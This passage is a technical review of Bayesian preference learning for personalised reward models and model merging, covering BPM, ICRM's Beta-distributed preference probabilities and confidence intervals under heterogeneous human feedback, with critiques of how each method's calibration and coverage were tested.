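The weights and τ can be hard to separate. Suppose the only rewards are accuracy and brevity, and in each pair of outputs, one leads by 1 on accuracy and the other leads by 1 on brevity. A person who picks the more accurate output 80% of the time may put a weight of 0.67 on accuracy and 0.33 on brevity and answer consistently (τ = 0.25), or may care only about accuracy and answer erratically (τ = 0.72). A pair in which one output leads by 1 on both rewards would separate these explanations, because w·d is then 1 whatever the weights are. The consistent person would pick the better output 98% of the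 time, and the erratic person 80%.

An analyst who fixed τ at 1 would always conclude from the 80% that the person cares only about accuracy. Oh, Lee and Ok (2024), in *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization*, illustrate this bias towards extreme weights and show that, with a fixed noise setting, the estimate may never converge to the true weights. After each answer, they instead multiply the posterior by 1 − γ for weights that agree with the answer and by γ for weights that don't, where γ is below one half. They prove that the estimate then converges, but the posterior spread depends on the γ they choose. They report only a MAP estimate. The posterior usually peaks over a whole region, and their program picks a random point from it, so the estimate doesn't show how large the region is.

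BPM draws from the joint posterior of w and τ with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of MCMC that suits dozens of parameters. NUTS uses the slope of the log posterior to simulate a particle moving across it, and ends each path when the particle starts to turn back. Successive draws are therefore usually much less alike than in Metropolis sampling, which takes small random steps. BPM runs four chains, keeps 2,000 draws from each, and requires the chains to agree and every weight to have an effective sample size of at least 400. Each draw contains a set of weights and a temperature. Using only the weights averages over τ, because temperatures appear in the draws roughly in proportion to their posterior probability.

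### The mean sets the merged model

BPM uses the posterior mean of w as the merge coefficients, which are equal before the person has answered any questions. The merged model discards the spread, the covariances and τ. If the posterior gives even odds that a person cares only about accuracy or only about brevity, BPM builds the same model as it would for someone known to want both equally.

The tests of BPM mainly used personas, which are language models told to judge outputs as, for example, an emergency doctor or a children's librarian. The same persona gave the feedback and judged the results. The table shows how often the personas preferred BPM's outputs after 100 and 500 comparisons.

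| BPM against | Summaries: 100, 500 | Captions: 100, 500 | Stories: 100, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coefficients | 92%, 88% | 77%, 79% | 64%, 76% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 75%, 84% | 72%, 75% | 57%, 72% |
| Posterior mode (MAP) | 29%, 51% | 58%, 59% | 50%, 52% |
| Maximum likelihood | 28%, 44% | 45%, 45% | 43%, 46% |
| Estimate that allows negative coefficients | 24%, 50% | 16%, 19% | 33%, 34% |

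BPM learned something from the answers, since it beat equal coefficients in every case. But the personas preferred the maximum-likelihood model to BPM in all six cases. The MAP row shows the effect of using the posterior mode instead of the mean, because both come from the same preference model and priors. After 100 comparisons, the personas strongly preferred the mode for summaries, preferred the mean for captions, and were evenly split on stories.

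These percentages leave out ties and judgments that changed when the outputs swapped places. Counting each of these as half a win lowers BPM's 88% on summaries to 74%.

The mean varies less than the maximum-likelihood estimate when the researchers draw a different set of answers. They measure the total absolute difference between two sets of coefficients, which can be at most 2 when the coefficients are non-negative. For summaries, this difference averaged 0.11 for BPM and 1.00 for maximum likelihood after 25 comparisons. BPM's average rose to 0.47 after 100 comparisons and fell to 0.24 after 500, so much of its early stability comes from the prior. After 25 comparisons, the mean had barely moved from equal coefficients, which may also explain why the personas preferred less cautious estimates.

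Reward weights are also not necessarily the best merge coefficients. For captions, the researchers used the inferred weights to score the outputs of 42 candidate models, and a single expert scored higher than the merged model in 125 of 126 tests. For summaries, however, merged models did much better in persona judgments than the highest-scoring candidate, so a posterior over someone's values is not enough to determine which model they would like.

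One researcher also acted as the user, judging captions first as the editor of a children's picture book and then as a magazine editor. In each role, the researcher preferred the model fitted to that role, by 89 to 5 and 93 to 3. The researcher couldn't see which model wrote each caption, but knew the hypothesis. A real user's preferences may also be less distinct.

### What the intervals learned

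The researchers also tested whether BPM's 90% credible intervals contain the true values of w/τ. They drew simulated people from the prior and generated their answers from the model. The intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Intervals computed from the prior alone contained them about as often (89.8% and 89.9%) and were slightly narrower.

This result is unsurprising because, when the true values come from the prior, both prior and posterior intervals have the right coverage by construction. The test therefore mainly checks the sampler. In further simulations, even after 100 comparisons, the intervals for the weights were at least 92% as wide as the prior's. Each answer carries little information because answers are noisy under the prior. At the prior's median temperature of 2, no pair can have a predicted probability above 62%.

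Coverage became less reliable when the prior was wrong. Doubling s in the fitted prior reduced coverage to between 71% and 77%. Randomly reversing 15% of the answers barely changed it.

Intervals can fail more seriously by missing the largest weight, and the paper warns that coverage averaged over all the weights can hide this. The researchers simulated people with one weight of 0.8 and the rest equal, and at two of the three temperatures they report average coverage between 93.8% and 96.6%. If the intervals always missed the large weight and always contained the small ones, average coverage would be 15/16 (93.8%) for stories and 28/29 (96.6%) for summaries. These match the ends of the reported range, so the intervals almost certainly missed the one weight that determines most of these people's choices. Reporting coverage separately for the largest weight would reveal such misses.

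BPM also reports U, the average posterior standard deviation of the weights divided by their average prior standard deviation. A U near 1 means the answers have barely reduced the model's uncertainty about the weights. Personas with lower U tended to have higher win rates against equal coefficients, though this relationship was weak for stories.

### A Beta distribution from a network

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes the preference probability itself with a Beta distribution instead of using reward weights. Its reward model, ICRM, takes up to 64 example comparisons as input along with the answers it scores. The examples can show one person's standards, so the model can adapt to that person without retraining.

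A Beta(a, b) distribution covers probabilities from 0 to 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the sum a + b is its concentration. The prior is the uniform Beta(1, 1). Each choice of the first answer adds 1 to a, and each choice of the second adds 1 to b.

| Posterior | Choices observed | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(7, 3) | 6 of 8 | 0.70 | 0.138 | 0.40 to 0.93 |
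| Beta(70, 30) | 69 of 98 | 0.70 | 0.046 | 0.61 to 0.79 |

Like the two 50% predictions earlier, these give the same prediction for the next choice, but eight more answers would change the first far more than the second.

ICRM has no such counts. Its network outputs a utility and a confidence score for each answer. The mean is the logistic function of the difference between the two utilities, and the two confidence scores determine the concentration. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the examples come from other prompts, so they are not repeated observations of the pair being judged.

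Their training objective rewards predicting the recorded choice and penalizes KL divergence from the uniform prior with weight λ/N, where N is the number of examples. They prove that, for a single recorded choice, the concentration that optimizes this objective is 2 + N/λ. Bayes' rule would add 1 to the prior's concentration of 2, whereas training adds 80 with eight examples and λ = 0.1, the setting in their main experiments.

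The same calculation applies to pairs with mixed labels. If 70% of labels favour the first answer, the best distribution with eight examples is Beta(57, 25) when λ = 0.1 and Beta(6.6, 3.4) when λ = 1, whether ten people or ten thousand labelled the pair. A training setting alone can therefore make the posterior wide or narrow, and Hong and colleagues found higher concentrations with smaller λ. The concentration also rises with the number of examples, even if they are irrelevant. A real network won't reach this optimum for every pair, so its confidence scores might still contain some information.

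Their experiments mostly test the mean. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, so the model uses the examples. In what they call a calibration test, they reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. The average error fell from 0.099 with 8 examples to 0.076 with 64. But this measure counts the model's choices and ignores its probabilities. If 30% of the examples are reversed, a model could reasonably give the majority preference a 70% probability on every new pair, and it would then never choose the reversed preference. A model that took this approach at every share tested would have an average error of about 0.2, worse than ICRM's.

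In one experiment, Hong and colleagues multiplied each answer's utility by a function of its confidence score and trained a small model on mathematics with the product as the reward. The trained model solved 53.8% of test problems, compared with 51.4% using an ordinary reward model. With λ = 0.5, it solved 50.2%. They did not test the utility alone, so the gain may not come from the confidence scores. Testing the concentration directly would require checking whether the observed shares fall inside the predicted intervals for pairs that many people have judged.

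### Intervals when people differ in reliability

ICRM and BPM adapt to whoever supplies the comparisons. A developer with comparisons from many people may want one reward for everyone. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that most methods for computing intervals from such data give them for the scores of whole language models. But RLHF often needs an interval for the reward of each answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) constructs such intervals by assuming that everyone shares the same reward and differs only in reliability.

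In their model, a person with characteristics x, such as age or education, prefers A to B with probability σ(k(x) × reward gap). The reliability k(x) is high for careful experts, zero for people who guess and negative for people who tend to pick the worse answer. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and k(x) is a known baseline plus a weighted sum of the person's characteristics. The baseline fixes the scale of the rewards, which the choices alone cannot determine.

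The likelihood can have local maxima that are not the global maximum, so the program alternates between improving the reward weights and improving the reliability weights. The three researchers prove that this converges if it starts close enough to the true values, the people and answers vary enough, and the two sets of weights interact only weakly. The estimates are then approximately normal in large samples, which gives confidence intervals for reward gaps and a test of whether two answers differ. The researchers also propose a version of best-of-n sampling that picks the answer with the highest lower confidence bound. They prove that its expected shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. They also report that, on real language-model data, it can improve on choosing the answer with the highest estimated reward.

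These intervals describe uncertainty about the shared reward, so they are valid only if a shared reward exists. In the example of detailed and concise answers, there isn't one. Suppose x records each person's group and the analyst sets the baseline reliability to 1 for people who like detail. The best fit is then a reward for detail, with a reliability of −1 for everyone who prefers concision. If the analyst uses the other group as the baseline, the fit is equally good but the reward favours concision. Which preference counts as correct, and which group looks adversarial, therefore depend on an arbitrary coding choice.

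If x does not record the group, the two preferences cancel out. With one choice from each of 1,000 people, the estimated gap would be about zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.12. A reader would probably conclude that people hardly care which answer they get, even though everyone has a strong preference.
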